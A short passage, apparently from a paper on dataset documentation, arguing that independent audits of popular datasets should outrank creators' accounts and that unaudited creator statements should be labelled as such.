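Outsiders have sometimes audited a dataset, as with the German credit data, Iris, Adult and the two Kaggle tables, but in most cases they published long after the data had become popular. An audit that cites its evidence should normally outrank the creator's account wherever the two conflict. If there is no such audit, the record can still include the creator's statements, but it should label them as such. A model's agreement with a statement like "we sampled consecutive patients" then shows only that the model matches the creator's account, and the checker knows how much more work it would take to confirm the statement.
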